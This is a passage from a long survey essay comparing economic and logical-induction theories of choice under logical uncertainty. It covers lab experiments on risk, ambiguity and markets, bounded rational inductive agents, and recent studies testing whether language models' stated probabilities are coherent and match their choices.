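The means show prospect theory's pattern even though nobody in the example has such preferences or uses a shortcut that would produce it. The data contain signs of such carelessness. According to Simonsohn, 21% of Oprea's subjects gave incoherent answers, such as valuing a 10% chance of $25 above a 90% chance, compared with about 3% in earlier experiments. Even among those who got every question right, the share was 12.4%. Sohn (2025), in *New Comment on Oprea (2024)*, reports a still higher figure for mirrors, with 55% of subjects valuing 90 boxes of $25 less than 10 such boxes. Subjects who passed this test gave valuations much closer to the right amounts.

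In *Initial Reply to Banki, Simonsohn, Walatka and Wu (2025)*, Oprea (2025) answers that the result depends on using medians. Among the subjects who got every question right, the mean errors still follow prospect theory and are statistically significant in every task. About three quarters of the errors run in that direction, whether or not the other subjects are included. He also says that the questions were meant to train people, who could retry each one until they got it right. Mistakes about mirrors fell by more than half from the first question to the last.

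Oprea's best evidence is against the idea that people mistook mirrors for lotteries. If they had, those who made more mistakes in training should have done worse only on mirrors, but their valuations of lotteries were also further from expected value. This does not answer the objection about careless answers, because a careless person is likely to be careless with both. The direction of the errors does not answer it either, since 90% of random answers between $0 and $25 would be above $2.50. The correlation between lotteries and mirrors has the same weakness, as the critics argue in a revised abstract that Wu (2025) posted in *Comment on Oprea's latest AER paper*.

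Part of the disagreement is about words. Simonsohn calls it measurement error when someone picks a middling number to avoid thinking, whereas Oprea would count this as a response to complexity. The rest is about whether people do the same when the choice is simple. Asking them to choose between a set of boxes and a sure sum helps answer this, because random answers then push the results towards an even split rather than towards the pattern prospect theory predicts. The evidence from such choices conflicts. Oprea cites a 2023 experiment by Ferdinand Vieider in which people chose almost identically with mirrors and lotteries. Simonsohn cites a 2025 experiment by George Wu, one of his co-authors, in which people took more risks for unlikely gains than for likely ones, but showed no such difference with the corresponding mirrors.

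In *Relating Risky to Riskless Preferences, and Their Joint Irrationality* (2025), Peter Wakker accepts that options without risk can produce these errors but thinks Oprea draws the wrong conclusion from them. He points out that Kahneman and Tversky never claimed the pattern was rational or confined to risk. They derived it from general features of perception, such as judging changes instead of totals, so complexity may help to explain prospect theory without replacing it. Wakker fairly corrects the claim that the mirrors refute prospect theory, but his argument doesn't settle how often a person's price for a lottery is a mistake she would correct if someone showed her the calculation.

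### When removing uncertainty does help

Removing uncertainty improved choices much more clearly in an experiment about buying companies. Martínez-Marquina, Niederle and Vespa (2019), in *Failures in Contingent Reasoning*, note that a decision with several possible states is harder than one with a single known state because there are more cases to consider and because nobody knows which case is real. They kept the number of cases the same and removed only the uncertainty.

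In the usual problem, a buyer offers a price for a firm without knowing whether its value is low or high. The owner knows the value and sells only if the price is at least that high. Suppose the two values are $20 and $120, both equally likely, and the firm is worth 50% more to the buyer than to the owner. If she offers $20, she gets only the low-value firm, which is worth $30 to her, so she gains $10 half the time. If she offers $120, she always buys but loses $15 on average. Offering $70 is clearly a mistake, since she still gets only the low-value firm and pays $50 more for it.

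The other version has two firms, one of each value, and the buyer offers both the same price. A price of $20 earns $10 for certain, $120 loses $30, and $70 loses $40. Every total is twice the average in the first version, so the calculation is the same. In both versions, the best price is always either the low value or the high value. The table gives the shares of prices over all rounds, as reported in the *Online Appendices for "Failures in Contingent Reasoning"*.

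| Price named | One firm, value unknown | Two firms, values known |
|---|---|---|
| Exactly the low value | 42.7% | 53.9% |
| Exactly the high value | 21.3% | 17.2% |
| Any other price | 36.0% | 28.9% |

The gap remained after practice. In the last ten rounds, 43.0% of prices equalled the low value in the first version and 55.5% in the second. Even with no uncertainty, more than a quarter of prices could not have been the best choice, so uncertainty explains only part of the difficulty.

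Piermont and Zuazo-Garin cite this study as evidence that reducing uncertainty improves reasoning about contingencies. They also prove that if an agent learns an event and rules out the states in which it is false, she keeps every implication she already saw and may see new ones. But the buyer facing two firms has not ruled anything out, because she still has to consider both a low-value firm and a high-value one. The theorem explains why having fewer cases helps, while the experiment shows that certainty helps even when the number of cases stays the same.

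This seems to conflict with Oprea's result that removing risk made little difference. He suggests that risk makes an already difficult problem harder, and 22% of his subjects showed the pattern in mirrors but more strongly in lotteries. The tasks also differ, since valuing a mirror requires taking an average, whereas the buyer has to work out which firms she would get at each price. People may give up on that more readily when only one of the firms exists.

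### Unknown urns and two-stage lotteries

Other experiments test whether people avoid Ellsberg's urns because they have not worked out the odds. Suppose someone draws a ticket numbered from 0 to 10, puts that many red balls in an urn, and adds black balls to make ten. The chance of drawing red is the average of 0/10, 1/10 and so on up to 10/10, which is one half. A bet on this urn is a *compound lottery*, a lottery whose prizes are themselves lotteries. A person *reduces* it if she treats it as the single lottery with the same overall odds. Anyone who pays less for this bet than for one on an urn with five balls of each colour has not reduced it, even though she knows all the probabilities.

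In *Ellsberg Revisited*, Halevy (2007) added compound lotteries to Ellsberg's experiment and found that subjects' attitudes to these lotteries and to ambiguity were tightly associated. One group reduced compound lotteries and did not mind ambiguity. Two other groups linked the attitudes in different ways, which fit different theories of ambiguity. The association makes sense if people think of an urn with 100 balls in unknown proportions as a lottery over its 101 possible compositions. They may then dislike it for the same reason they dislike the urn whose composition is decided by drawing a ticket.

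Later experiments confirmed the association but found exceptions. In one, most of the subjects who were neutral towards ambiguity failed to reduce compound lotteries. Almost a quarter of those who did reduce them were not neutral towards ambiguity, all of them from the more quantitatively sophisticated part of the sample. These subjects could evidently combine probabilities, so a failure to do so cannot explain their attitude to the unknown urn. *Ellsberg Re-revisited* (2016), an experiment with students and policy makers, reports a much stronger association when the first-stage probabilities are subjective than when they are known. Most subjects reduced compound lotteries with known probabilities if the probabilities were simple enough.

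Failing to reduce a compound lottery is not necessarily a mistake, either. Someone may understand that the overall chance is one half and still dislike having to pass through two stages. Researchers cannot tell from choices whether someone made a mistake or disliked the two stages, so they have started to look at how people reach their choices. In the preprint *Using eye-tracking to examine strategies for evaluating compound lotteries*, Hajimoladarvish and Shashidhara (2025) try to distinguish between people who work backwards from the last stage and people who work forwards from the first.

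Changing how a choice is presented gives more direct evidence of a missed logical relation. In Ellsberg's urn with three colours, for example, the choice between "red or yellow" and "black or yellow" matters only if the ball is red or black. In *Contingent Thinking and the Sure-Thing Principle*, Esponda and Vespa compared the standard presentation of such problems with one that directs people to the states in which their choice matters. They found that the difference in presentation accounts for a large part of several classic anomalies, including the Ellsberg paradox and overbidding in auctions. A person who merely dislikes unknown odds has no reason to change her mind when shown where her choice matters.

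### Do traders remove the errors?

People who misprice an event lose money to people who don't, so trade might correct prices even if most traders make mistakes. Sonnemann and colleagues looked for one such mistake, the pull towards equal probabilities. In the version published in 2013, they compared prices for the same events in markets that divided the possibilities differently. They ran a two-hour laboratory experiment and a field experiment that lasted several weeks and covered professional basketball and the football World Cup. How the possibilities were divided affected prices in both experiments.

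An invented example shows why trade can leave the error in place. Two markets take bets on how many games a basketball team will win, and traders give it a 50% chance of winning more than 50. One market lists "40 or fewer", "41 to 50" and "more than 50". The other lists "50 or fewer", "51 to 60" and "more than 60". Dividing probability equally among the listed ranges would give more than 50 wins a probability of one third in the first market and two thirds in the second. If prices settle halfway between those figures and the traders' own 50% estimate, a bet on more than 50 wins costs about 42 cents in the first market and 58 cents in the second.

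A trader with access to both could buy at 42 cents, sell at 58, and keep the difference whatever the team did. A trader in only one of them sees three prices that add up to a dollar, so he has no sure profit. He can buy the 42-cent bet if he thinks it is worth 50, but he has an even chance of losing his 42 cents. He needs many such bets before the profit becomes reliable, and he may not find them in a two-hour session.

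Sonnemann and colleagues also found signs of the bias in two established markets, one for bets on economic statistics and one for horse races. This evidence is weaker because nobody varied how those markets divided the possibilities, and horse-race prices could be too even for other reasons, such as a taste for long shots. The researchers accept that other theories might explain any one of their four results, and they base their argument on all four together.

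The results count against the view that a market with money at stake will quickly remove such errors, but not against the logical induction criterion, which permits any finite run of mistakes. The criterion also applies to every efficient strategy, including those no trader has thought of, and lets each one bet on any sentence at the going price. Real traders, however, have limited funds and can bet only on what the market lists. Unbiased prices would not have confirmed the criterion either, because some untried strategy might still have made unlimited profits. The criterion also does not predict how fast people will close a gap of 16 cents, which an experiment can measure.

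### Which theories the findings favour

If the errors with mirrors are genuine, they favour theories in which people choose among descriptions. Blume and colleagues' theory can treat "the average of these boxes" and "$22.50" as different options for an agent that has not connected them, while Lipman's theorem and Piermont's hypothetical expected utility cannot. But Blume and colleagues' theory would fit the opposite errors just as well, so the direction of the errors does not support it. If the critics are right that most of the errors are careless answers, the errors favour none of these theories.

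None of these theories explains why, in the experiment with the two firms, an agent should see an implication more easily when both cases are real than when only one is. A theory of attention or effort might explain this, but these theories leave out that part of Savage's problem.

Coarse contingencies do not explain a dislike of the urn filled by ticket, since the bettor knows every possible composition and its probability. Coarse contingencies and Lipman's agent, who has coarse states and faultless logic, both remain good explanations for the sophisticated subjects who reduce compound lotteries but still care about ambiguity. The experiments do not distinguish these two explanations from each other or from a plain dislike of unknown odds. Esponda and Vespa's result supports a missed logical relation as the explanation for people who change their choice when they see where the choice matters.

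The market prices fit Ahn and Ergin's theory of weights, but they fit equally well with the simpler explanation that traders start by dividing probability equally and then adjust too little.

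## Whether probabilities for logical facts are enough to choose by

An economist who sees an agent take $190 instead of the box infers that the agent assigns some probability to the digit being 1. Logical induction supplies the probability but does not determine the choice. Both approaches need a link between belief and action, and *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another* (2026) makes the general point that a subjective probability has testable content only if it is related to what the agent does.

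The obvious way to choose using probabilities for logical facts is to apply the expected utility formula. This works for the choice between the box and the $190 because the digit does not depend on what the agent does. The formula has problems when the agent must also estimate facts about itself.

### Actions the agent never takes

If the agent is a program, its choice follows from its code and its input, just as the digit follows from the definition of √2. "The agent takes the $10" is then a mathematical sentence, and a logical inductor assigns it a probability. Garrabrant (2017), in *Two Major Obstacles for Logical Inductor Decision Theory*, shows what can go wrong when an agent that uses a logical inductor chooses between $5 and $10. The agent uses the inductor to estimate how much it will receive conditional on taking each option, and picks the option with the higher estimate.

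With some logical inductors, this agent ends up always taking the $5. Traders can bet on a conditional estimate through a contract that is void if the condition turns out false. Suppose one trader starts with most of the money and uses it to keep the estimated payoff at $5 for taking the $5 and at zero for taking the $10. The agent then takes the $5, so the trader's bets about the $5 are accurate and its bets about the $10 are void. The trader loses nothing and can do the same the next day.

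This does not violate the logical induction criterion. The probability of "the agent takes the $10 and receives nothing" has to approach zero because the sentence is false. But the probability of "the agent takes the $10" also approaches zero, so the ratio of the two, which is the conditional probability of receiving nothing given that the agent takes the $10, can be anything. An agent could avoid this problem by deducing that taking the $10 yields $10 and treating this as certain, provided it kept some probability of taking the $10. This does not work if the agent has to learn the payoff from experience.

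Garrabrant considers making the agent experiment by taking any action whose price falls below a small number ε. The contracts about the $10 then sometimes pay out, the trader loses money, and the agent eventually takes the $10 in all but a small share of rounds. But an agent that makes many decisions this way will also keep trying actions that could be disastrous.

Experiments can mislead the agent as well. Suppose the agent receives, in addition to the $5 or $10, $100 times the inductor's price for "the agent takes the $5". Always taking the $5 would earn about $105 a round, while always taking the $10 would earn about $10. But the inductor cannot predict which action an experiment will select, so its price is the same either way, and the $10 looks $5 better in every comparison. The agent therefore learns to take the $10 nearly always and misses the larger reward.

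A better predictor does not solve every problem. In another of Garrabrant's examples, the agent sees the result of a coin toss and a powerful predictor does not. If the coin lands heads, the agent also receives $100 multiplied by the probability the predictor assigns to the agent taking the $5 on tails. The best plan is to take the $5 on tails and the $10 on heads, which yields $5 on tails and $110 on heads, an average of $57.50. But an agent that has seen tails gains nothing by taking the $5, and one that has seen heads can no longer affect what it would have done on tails. The agent therefore takes the $10 in both cases and averages $10. Poker players face the same problem when they try not to reveal their cards.

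In ordinary decision theory, the agent could choose a whole plan using the probabilities it held before the coin toss. Garrabrant knew of no way to do this when the agent is uncertain about a logical fact, because a logical inductor has no prior to go back to.

### An offer that defeats omniscience

An agent that knew every logical consequence of its knowledge would not have to rely on prices, but it would face a worse difficulty. *A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality* (Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer, 2023) describes a choice called the *simplified adversarial offer*. A safe option pays 1/2. A contrary option pays 1 if the agent's program picks the safe option in this same problem, and 0 otherwise.

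| What the agent's program picks | Value of the safe option | Value of the contrary option |
|---|---|---|
| Safe option | 1/2 | 1 |
| Contrary option | 1/2 | 0 |

Suppose the agent chooses deterministically and is logically omniscient. It then knows which option its program picks, and so knows what both options are worth. In each row, the option it does not pick is worth more. If the agent always picked the better option, it would pick something other than what it knows it will pick, which is a contradiction. So no logically omniscient agent can comply with the standard theory here, although an agent that takes the safe option gets 1/2 every time.

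The economists' axioms assume that the state does not depend on the act. In Savage's framework, the agent has to consider taking the contrary option in a state where its program picks the safe one. This combination is impossible, but theories without logical omniscience can allow it. In Blume and colleagues' theory, for example, the contrary option is the program "if the agent picks the safe option, then 1, else 0", and the agent may give the test any probability. If it gives the test a probability of 60%, it values the contrary option at 0.6, takes it and gets nothing. The axioms avoid the contradiction, but they don't solve the agent's problem, because it can hold the same belief in every later round and still satisfy them all.

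A logical inductor would correct the 60% but would not correct the choice. Suppose the agent takes the contrary option when the price of "the agent picks the safe option" is above 50 cents, and the safe option otherwise. That sentence is then true exactly when its price is 50 cents or less, and the price approaches 50 cents, as happens with other sentences whose truth depends on their own price in this way. If each result becomes known quickly, the agent will pick each option about half the time and receive an average payoff of only about 1/4. Its mistake is to value the contrary option as if taking it left the state unchanged.

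A modeller could instead define states by what each option would yield if the agent took it. The contrary option yields nothing whenever the agent takes it, so the axioms would favour the safe option. But by defining the states this way, the modeller would have solved the problem before the agent ranked anything.

*Embedded Agency* (2019), by Abram Demski and Scott Garrabrant, illustrates the usual separation of agent and world with a man playing a video game. He observes the game only through the screen, affects it only through the controller, and can hold the whole game in his head. Savage's assumption suits such a player, and it suits most shoppers, since the price of bread does not depend on a forecast of what one shopper will buy. It suits an agent less well when someone predicts what the agent will do, as opponents in a game try to.

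Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues at Google (2025) drop the separation in *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence*. They model agents that predict their own actions along with the rest of the world and treat their own choices as evidence about what similar agents will do. In their example, a *prisoner's dilemma*, each player does better by defecting whatever the other does, but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. An agent playing against an exact copy of itself expects the copy to choose as it does, so it cooperates.

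These agents' predictions converge to the truth if one of their hypotheses correctly describes the whole world, including the agent itself. This condition is called a *grain of truth*. Meulemans and colleagues meet it for a very wide class of hypotheses by using reflective oracles, idealized devices that answer questions about programs that can themselves consult the device. Their approach helps explain how an ideal reasoner could predict itself, but it does not help an agent that doesn't have time to calculate a digit.

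### Promises and tests

Oesterheld and colleagues' own theory requires less. Their agent faces an endless series of decisions, each with finitely many options, and receives a reward between 0 and 1 for the option it takes. The theory doesn't use the rewards the other options would have given. In each round *t*, the agent also states an estimate *e*ₜ of the reward *r*ₜ it is about to receive.

A *hypothesis* is a procedure that recommends an option in each round and promises a reward for taking it. The theory usually considers every hypothesis that some program can compute within a given time limit. A *bounded rational inductive agent* has to satisfy two requirements:

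- **No overestimation.** The average of *e*ₜ − *r*ₜ over all rounds so far must not stay above zero in the long run.
- **Coverage.** If a hypothesis promises more than the agent's estimate in infinitely many rounds, the agent must have tested it by taking the option it recommends. The hypothesis's record, which is the sum of *r*ₜ minus the promised reward over the tests, must fall without limit across the rounds in which the agent rejects it.

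Without the promises, an agent could judge hypotheses only by their average reward, which depends on when it tests them. Suppose the options are sums of money between 0 and 1. One policy takes the largest sum, and another takes the smallest sum above 1/2 if there is one. If the agent tests the first policy only in rounds where every sum is below 1/2, that policy will look worse than the second, even though it is better. But if a hypothesis recommends the largest sum and promises exactly that amount, its promise is accurate in every round, so the agent can never accumulate evidence for rejecting it.

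Together, the two requirements handle the adversarial offer. Suppose a hypothesis recommends the safe option and promises 1/2. That promise always holds, so the agent can reject the hypothesis only finitely often. From some round on, the agent's estimate is therefore at least 1/2, and it must earn at least 1/2 on average to avoid overestimating. The contrary option pays nothing when taken, so the agent must take the safe option in all but a vanishing share of rounds. By the same argument, the agent choosing between $5 and $10 learns to take the $10.

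In round *t*, the agent chooses between a sure amount *x*ₜ and the 2ᵗ-th binary digit of π, which pays 1 or 0. A hypothesis that recommends the sure amount and promises *x*ₜ is always right, so the agent's estimates must eventually be at least *x*ₜ. Another hypothesis recommends the digit and promises slightly less than 1/2. If the agent cannot predict the digits better than chance, its tests of this hypothesis will average 1/2, more than the hypothesis promises, so its estimates must also approach at least 1/2. To earn that much, the agent has to take the digit when *x*ₜ is below 1/2 and the sure amount when *x*ₜ is above 1/2, in all but a vanishing share of rounds.

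### An auction among hypotheses

Oesterheld and colleagues construct such an agent, which holds an auction among hypotheses in every round. Each hypothesis bids the reward it promises or all its wealth, whichever is less. The agent follows the highest bidder's recommendation and adopts the winning bid as its estimate of the reward. The winner pays its bid and receives the reward.

Suppose hypotheses A and B each have a wealth of 1. A recommends an option with a sure reward of 0.6 and predicts 0.6, while B recommends an option whose reward is a digit of π and predicts 1. B wins with a bid of 1 and loses all its wealth if the digit is 0. In that case, A wins the next round, pays 0.6 and receives 0.6.

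To give failed hypotheses further chances, the agent pays every hypothesis a small allowance. One suitable allowance for the *i*th hypothesis in round *n* is

A(*n*, *i*) = 1 ÷ (*n* × *i*²)

Each hypothesis receives an allowance that adds up to an unlimited amount over time. If a hypothesis keeps predicting more than the winning bid but has too little money to win, it must therefore have lost an unlimited amount in tests. This ensures coverage. The agent's total overestimation cannot exceed the total allowance, and the allowance per round shrinks towards zero, so the agent does not overestimate in the long run.

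A larger allowance lets a hypothesis outbid the others sooner but permits more overestimation. With the formula above, the average overestimate after 1,000 rounds is at most about 0.012, but if the other bids stay at 0.5, the tenth hypothesis needs about 3 × 10²¹ rounds to outbid them. Dividing by the square root of *n* instead of *n* shortens the wait to about 660 rounds but raises the limit on the average overestimate after 1,000 rounds to about 0.10.

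The agent needs only slightly more computing time than the hypotheses it considers, whereas Garrabrant and colleagues' algorithm for logical induction is impractically slow. If the agent had no more time than the hypotheses, a hypothesis could calculate the agent's choice, recommend a different option and promise a reward of 1. The agent would never test that hypothesis, because it would never take the recommended option.

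### What the agent earns

Oesterheld and colleagues prove that if an efficient procedure can identify, in every round, an option with a reward of at least *L*ₜ, an efficiently computable amount, the agent's average reward will be at least the average of *L*ₜ in the long run. The agent therefore avoids Dutch books in the limit, as long as it can decline the bets. A similar theorem covers options with unpredictable rewards. If no procedure within the agent's computing limits can pick out rounds in which an option gives a reward above or below its mean, the agent will earn at least that mean on average.

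Suppose an agent faces an endless series of boxes, each with its own unpredictable digit. By the second theorem, it learns to choose the box over $170 but $190 over the box. Knowing the digit before choosing between the box and $190 is worth $9 a round, so if the agent can buy the calculation for $5, it learns to do so. This partly answers Savage's question about the cost of thinking, but it covers only thinking that is among the agent's options. The theory deducts nothing for the time the agent spends running the hypotheses.

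When two of these agents play a game against each other, they can settle arbitrarily close to any pattern of play that gives each of them more than it could guarantee itself with a fixed action. In the prisoner's dilemma, this includes cooperation. A hypothesis that recommends defecting may promise a high reward, but if the agent tests it only in rounds when the other player also defects, the reward will be lower than promised. The theorem shows only that cooperation is possible, not that it is likely, and the proof relies on the two agents coordinating their tests.

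Programs that can read each other's code can cooperate without using probabilities. Levine describes FairBot, a program that cooperates if and only if it can prove that its opponent will cooperate with it. Two FairBots cooperate, and no opponent can defect against a FairBot that cooperates, as long as the proofs lead only to true conclusions.

### The objection to minimizing regret

Computer scientists who study repeated choice often require instead that an agent's average *regret* approach zero, where regret is the difference between what the best available option would have yielded and what the agent received. In the adversarial offer, a deterministic agent has a regret of 1/2 whichever option it takes. An agent can meet the requirement if it can randomize in a way the environment cannot predict. Oesterheld and colleagues accept that artificial agents can almost always do this, but object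 to a theory of rational choice that depends on it.

They also argue that minimizing regret can mean minimizing reward. In their example, option A pays 1/4 + *p*/2, where *p* is the probability that the agent takes A, and option B pays *p*/4 more than A. An agent that always takes B has no regret, but it earns only 1/4, the lowest expected reward possible. An agent that always takes A earns 3/4.

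| Probability of taking A | A pays | B pays | Expected reward | Expected regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0 |
| 1/2 | 0.50 | 0.625 | 0.5625 | 0.0625 |
| 1 | 0.75 | 1.00 | 0.75 | 0.25 |

The agent earns most by always taking A, but it has the least regret if it always takes B.

This is a version of *Newcomb's problem*, about which philosophers disagree. In the original, a predictor puts a large prize in a closed box only if it expects the agent to take that box and leave a second one containing a smaller prize. Evidential decision theory judges an option by how well the agent can expect to do given that it takes that option, and favours taking one box. Causal decision theory judges an option by its effects, and favours taking both because the prediction has already been made. Oesterheld and colleagues' agent learns to take one box, at least if the predictor is always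 right. In Garrabrant's example with the extra $100, the predictor cannot foresee a rare test, so Oesterheld and colleagues' theorem guarantees only about $10 a round.

*A causal modeling perspective on decision theory* (2026) finds that how well each theory performs in Newcomb's problem depends on how the agent's decision theory affects the prediction. This effect can range from none to total. The objection to regret is strongest when the effect is near total, as it is in the table, where *p* directly sets what both options pay. Oesterheld and colleagues also give a case that should be less contentious. If B always pays exactly what A pays, every agent has zero regret, although always taking A earns 0.75 and always taking B earns 0.25. Even someone who would take both boxes in Newcomb's problem has no reason to prefer B here, yet the regret standard does not distinguish the two policies.

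### One box, once

The agent in the theory of bounded inductive rationality is deliberately *myopic*. It learns to maximize its reward in the current round and ignores the effect on later ones, so it would not learn to give up a dollar today for ten tomorrow. The theory also leaves Garrabrant's difficulty with the coin toss unsolved. A hypothesis that recommends the $10 on tails always yields the $10 it promises, so the agent cannot keep rejecting that hypothesis for the sake of what it would earn on heads.

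Extending the auction to longer plans is difficult. Suppose an action leads to a reward of 0.9 or 0.3, depending on a coin toss the next day. A hypothesis should bid up to 0.6 for that reward. But if a rival can buy the reward for just over 0.6 after a favourable toss, the original bidder gets about 0.6 or 0.3, an average of 0.45. It will then bid only 0.45, and the agent may choose a worse action.

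The theory also lacks the coherence properties of logical induction. The agent estimates only the reward of the option it chooses, so it need not assign a probability to "the number is even", let alone the same probability it assigns to "its square is even". Oesterheld and colleagues leave open whether a modified criterion could provide such properties. They conjecture that logical inductors combined with randomization could be used to build agents that meet the existing criterion.

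All the guarantees concern the long run. The agent may choose badly for any finite number of rounds, and it may go on making mistakes forever as long as they become rare enough. Oesterheld and colleagues say that their theory cannot determine what odds someone should accept on Goldbach's conjecture, the unproved claim that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes. They argue that no theory could do this, or determine how best to use ten hours of computing time on an arbitrary problem.

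The agent at the blackboard faces a single box, so their criterion permits it to take either the box or the $190. The expected utility formula recommends the $190 once the agent supplies the one-in-ten probability, but neither the economists' axioms nor the logical induction criterion requires the agent to hold that probability on that day.

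## What the two approaches offer to AI agents

Language models now take bets, trade and decide when to stop calculating, so the theories ought to be of some use. A designer could use a theory to build an agent, an observer to predict what it will do, and an auditor to test whether its stated beliefs deserve any weight. Researchers have made the most progress with testing, and both approaches have contributed. Representation theorems give conditions under which choices fit beliefs, and Dutch books reveal inconsistent beliefs.

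### Choices and stated beliefs

A language model will give a probability when asked, but the number may be unrelated to what the model does next. *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another* describes a way to check this without assuming anything about the model's preferences. The researchers gave a model a patient's details and asked how likely a condition was. In a separate conversation, they gave it the same details and asked it to diagnose the condition, rule it out or defer.

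If the stated probability sums up everything the model has gathered about the patient, an observer who knows that probability should learn nothing more from the diagnosis about whether the patient is ill. Suppose a model reports 30% for 200 patients and diagnoses the condition in half of them. If 45% of the diagnosed patients turn out to have it, compared with 15% of the others, the model's choices reflect information that its 30% left out. A second condition is that, as the stated probability rises, the model's choices shift towards actions that are worth more if the patient is ill.

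The paper proves that both conditions hold exactly when the choices could have come from an agent that believes the stated probabilities and approximately maximizes expected utility, for some utility function. The researchers used this representation theorem to test four model settings on four diagnostic tasks (heart disease, diabetes, and fever and crying in children), with 200 cases per task. All 16 combinations failed the first condition. The table shows the average drop in an observer's prediction error when he knew the diagnosis as well as the probability.

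| Model | Fall in prediction error |
|---|---|
| GPT-5, high reasoning | 4.9% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 5.1% |
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 6.2% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 15.2% |

The margins of error for DeepSeek R1 and for GPT-5 with minimal reasoning include zero. The second condition held clearly in nine combinations and failed clearly in only one, Llama on fever. The stronger models' stated beliefs were therefore a fair but incomplete guide to their choices.

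The same models often gave an overall probability for a patient that contradicted the average of their probabilities for narrower groups. Models that did well on the tests of choice did not necessarily do well on this consistency test. Lipman's theory allows for this, since an agent can choose sensibly given its states even if some of them are impossible. The tests cannot detect a model that deliberately misreports its beliefs and acts to match.

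### Betting on its own success

In *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025) asked models from the Llama, GPT and Claude families to estimate their chances of solving each of 1,140 short programming tasks before attempting it. Every model overestimated its success rate, though most were better than chance at distinguishing tasks they would solve from tasks they would fail.

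The researchers then offered each model nine contracts in sequence, each of which paid $1 for a correct program and cost $1 for an incorrect one. Half the tasks were beyond the model's ability, so a model that accepted every contract would break even on average, and one that accepted only the tasks it could do would earn an average of 50 cents per contract offered. All the models remained overconfident throughout, but Claude Sonnet 3.5 learned from its losses and by the fifth contract was accepting only about half, so its profits rose. GPT-4.1 kept accepting too many and made almost nothing.

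Barkan and colleagues conclude that the models chose roughly rationally given their own estimates. For each level of past winnings *w*, they looked for the probability *p* that best separated the contracts a model accepted from those it declined. At that point a rational agent would be indifferent, so

*p* · u(*w* + 1) + (1 − *p*) · u(*w* − 1) = u(*w*)

They used this equation to derive a utility function for each model. If *p* is 0.6 when the model has won nothing so far, and u(0) = 0 and u(1) = 1, then u(−1) = −1.5, so losing a dollar lowers utility more than gaining one raises it.

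All the derived utility functions rise with profit, which Barkan and colleagues count in favour of rationality. But the equation guarantees this. It can be rewritten as

*p* · [u(*w* + 1) − u(*w*)] = (1 − *p*) · [u(*w*) − u(*w* − 1)]

so if one extra dollar raises utility, every extra dollar does, for any *p* strictly between 0 and 1. The evidence for rationality is therefore only that the models mostly kept to their thresholds. Even this evidence is generous to the models, because the researchers chose each threshold to fit the decisions, and each model gave its estimate and its decision in the same reply.

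A model that keeps accepting bad contracts because its estimates are optimistic can satisfy the economists' axioms forever, but it would fail as a bounded rational inductive agent, which must not overestimate its rewards in the long run. Working longer on a task did not reliably make models less overconfident. In a third experiment, with 499 longer software tasks, the Claude Sonnet models became more overconfident as they progressed, and only GPT-4o became much less overconfident. All these models date from 2025 or earlier, and the researchers turned off reasoning for the first two experiments, so newer models may do better.

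### Splitting events and restating them

Zhu and Griffiths (2024) found in *Incoherent Probability Judgments in Large Language Models* that language models often broke the rules of probability in the same ways as people. With later tests, we can ask which theory of human judgement, if any, the models fit.

In *Beyond Calibration*, Li, He and Li (2026) used 160 short texts, each with exactly one of three labels. They asked separately whether the label was X, whether it was not X, and whether it was either Y or Z. They compared Jev, a commercial model that returns probabilities instead of text, with Qwen3.8-27B, an open language model whose probabilities they took from the first word of its reply. Coherent answers must have the averages in the second column, whatever the correct labels are.

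| Statement | Coherent | Jev | Qwen3.8-27B |
|---|---|---|---|
| The label is X | 33.3% | 38.0% | 23.8% |
| The label is not X | 66.7% | 67.4% | 49.8% |
| The label is either Y or Z | 66.7% | 62.4% | 43.5% |

Jev's probabilities for the three labels add up to 114%, while those for a label and its negation add up to about 105%. Support theory predicts roughly this pattern, with the probabilities of two hypotheses adding up to about 100% and those of three adding up to more. It also predicts that "either Y or Z" will seem more likely than "not X", because "either Y or Z" lists the possibilities, but both models gave it a lower probability.

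Ahn and Ergin's theory fits Jev's answers slightly better. In its milder version, an event's weight is a mixture of its ordinary probability and a constant. If the ordinary probability makes up 84% of the mixture, the theory predicts 37.9% for "X" and 62.1% for "either Y or Z", very close to Jev's averages. But the theory attaches weights to events, so it also predicts 62.1% for "not X", whereas Jev gave 67.4%.

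Qwen's figures are low, but they do not match those of a cautious agent with coarse contingencies. Such an agent's confidence in the separate outcomes adds up to less than 100%, but it must be at least as confident of "Y or Z" as of Y and Z added together. Qwen's figures for Y and Z add up to 47.6%, and it gave "Y or Z" only 43.5%. Blume and colleagues' theory can accommodate all these figures because each description can have its own probability, but it could accommodate almost any other figures too.

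The results also depend on how researchers elicit a model's probabilities. When Li and colleagues took Qwen's probabilities from the first word of its reply, it rejected both a statement and its negation in 196 of 480 pairs. When they asked it to write out its probabilities, it rejected both in only 10 pairs but accepted both in 47. The bias reversed with the method, so it is hard to treat either set of numbers as the model's beliefs.

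Two other tests also give mixed results. *When "A or B" Is Less Likely than A* (2026) studies models that answer questions about images and give too little probability to an option that merges two others. Ahn and Ergin's theory allows a merged option to seem less likely than one of its parts, but Piermont's hypothetical expected utility does not, because it requires the agent to recognize every true implication. *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?* (2026) compares the numbers that models and people attach to opposite words, such as "likely" and "unlikely". Neither group's numbers were exact complements, as support theory predicts for two hypotheses, but the models came closer. The departure from the theory may show only what people take the words to mean.

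### One conversation or several

A model may contradict itself because it cannot identify two statements as equivalent, or because it never processes them together. In *From Prompts to Posteriors*, Filbry, Melo and Gal (2026) used Dutch books to distinguish between these explanations. They asked three models about future events, for example whether a film would score at least 95% on a review site. One of their three tests used two equivalent wordings of a question, so any difference between a model's answers would guarantee a trader a profit.

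When the researchers asked each question in a new conversation, they could construct a Dutch book in more than half the cases for almost every combination of model and test. When they asked the related questions in one conversation, this rate fell to 10% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and to one case in 30 for Gemma 4 31B. The stronger models could evidently apply the rules of probability to their earlier answers when those answers were in the same conversation.

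Ahn and Ergin's consumer also values two descriptions of a policy equally only when she sees them side by side. Lipman's agent, which cannot do the proof, would still treat the two pieces of information differently. But seeing the questions together is not always enough. When Li and colleagues sent Jev all ten questions about a text in one request, its answers were no more coherent than before.

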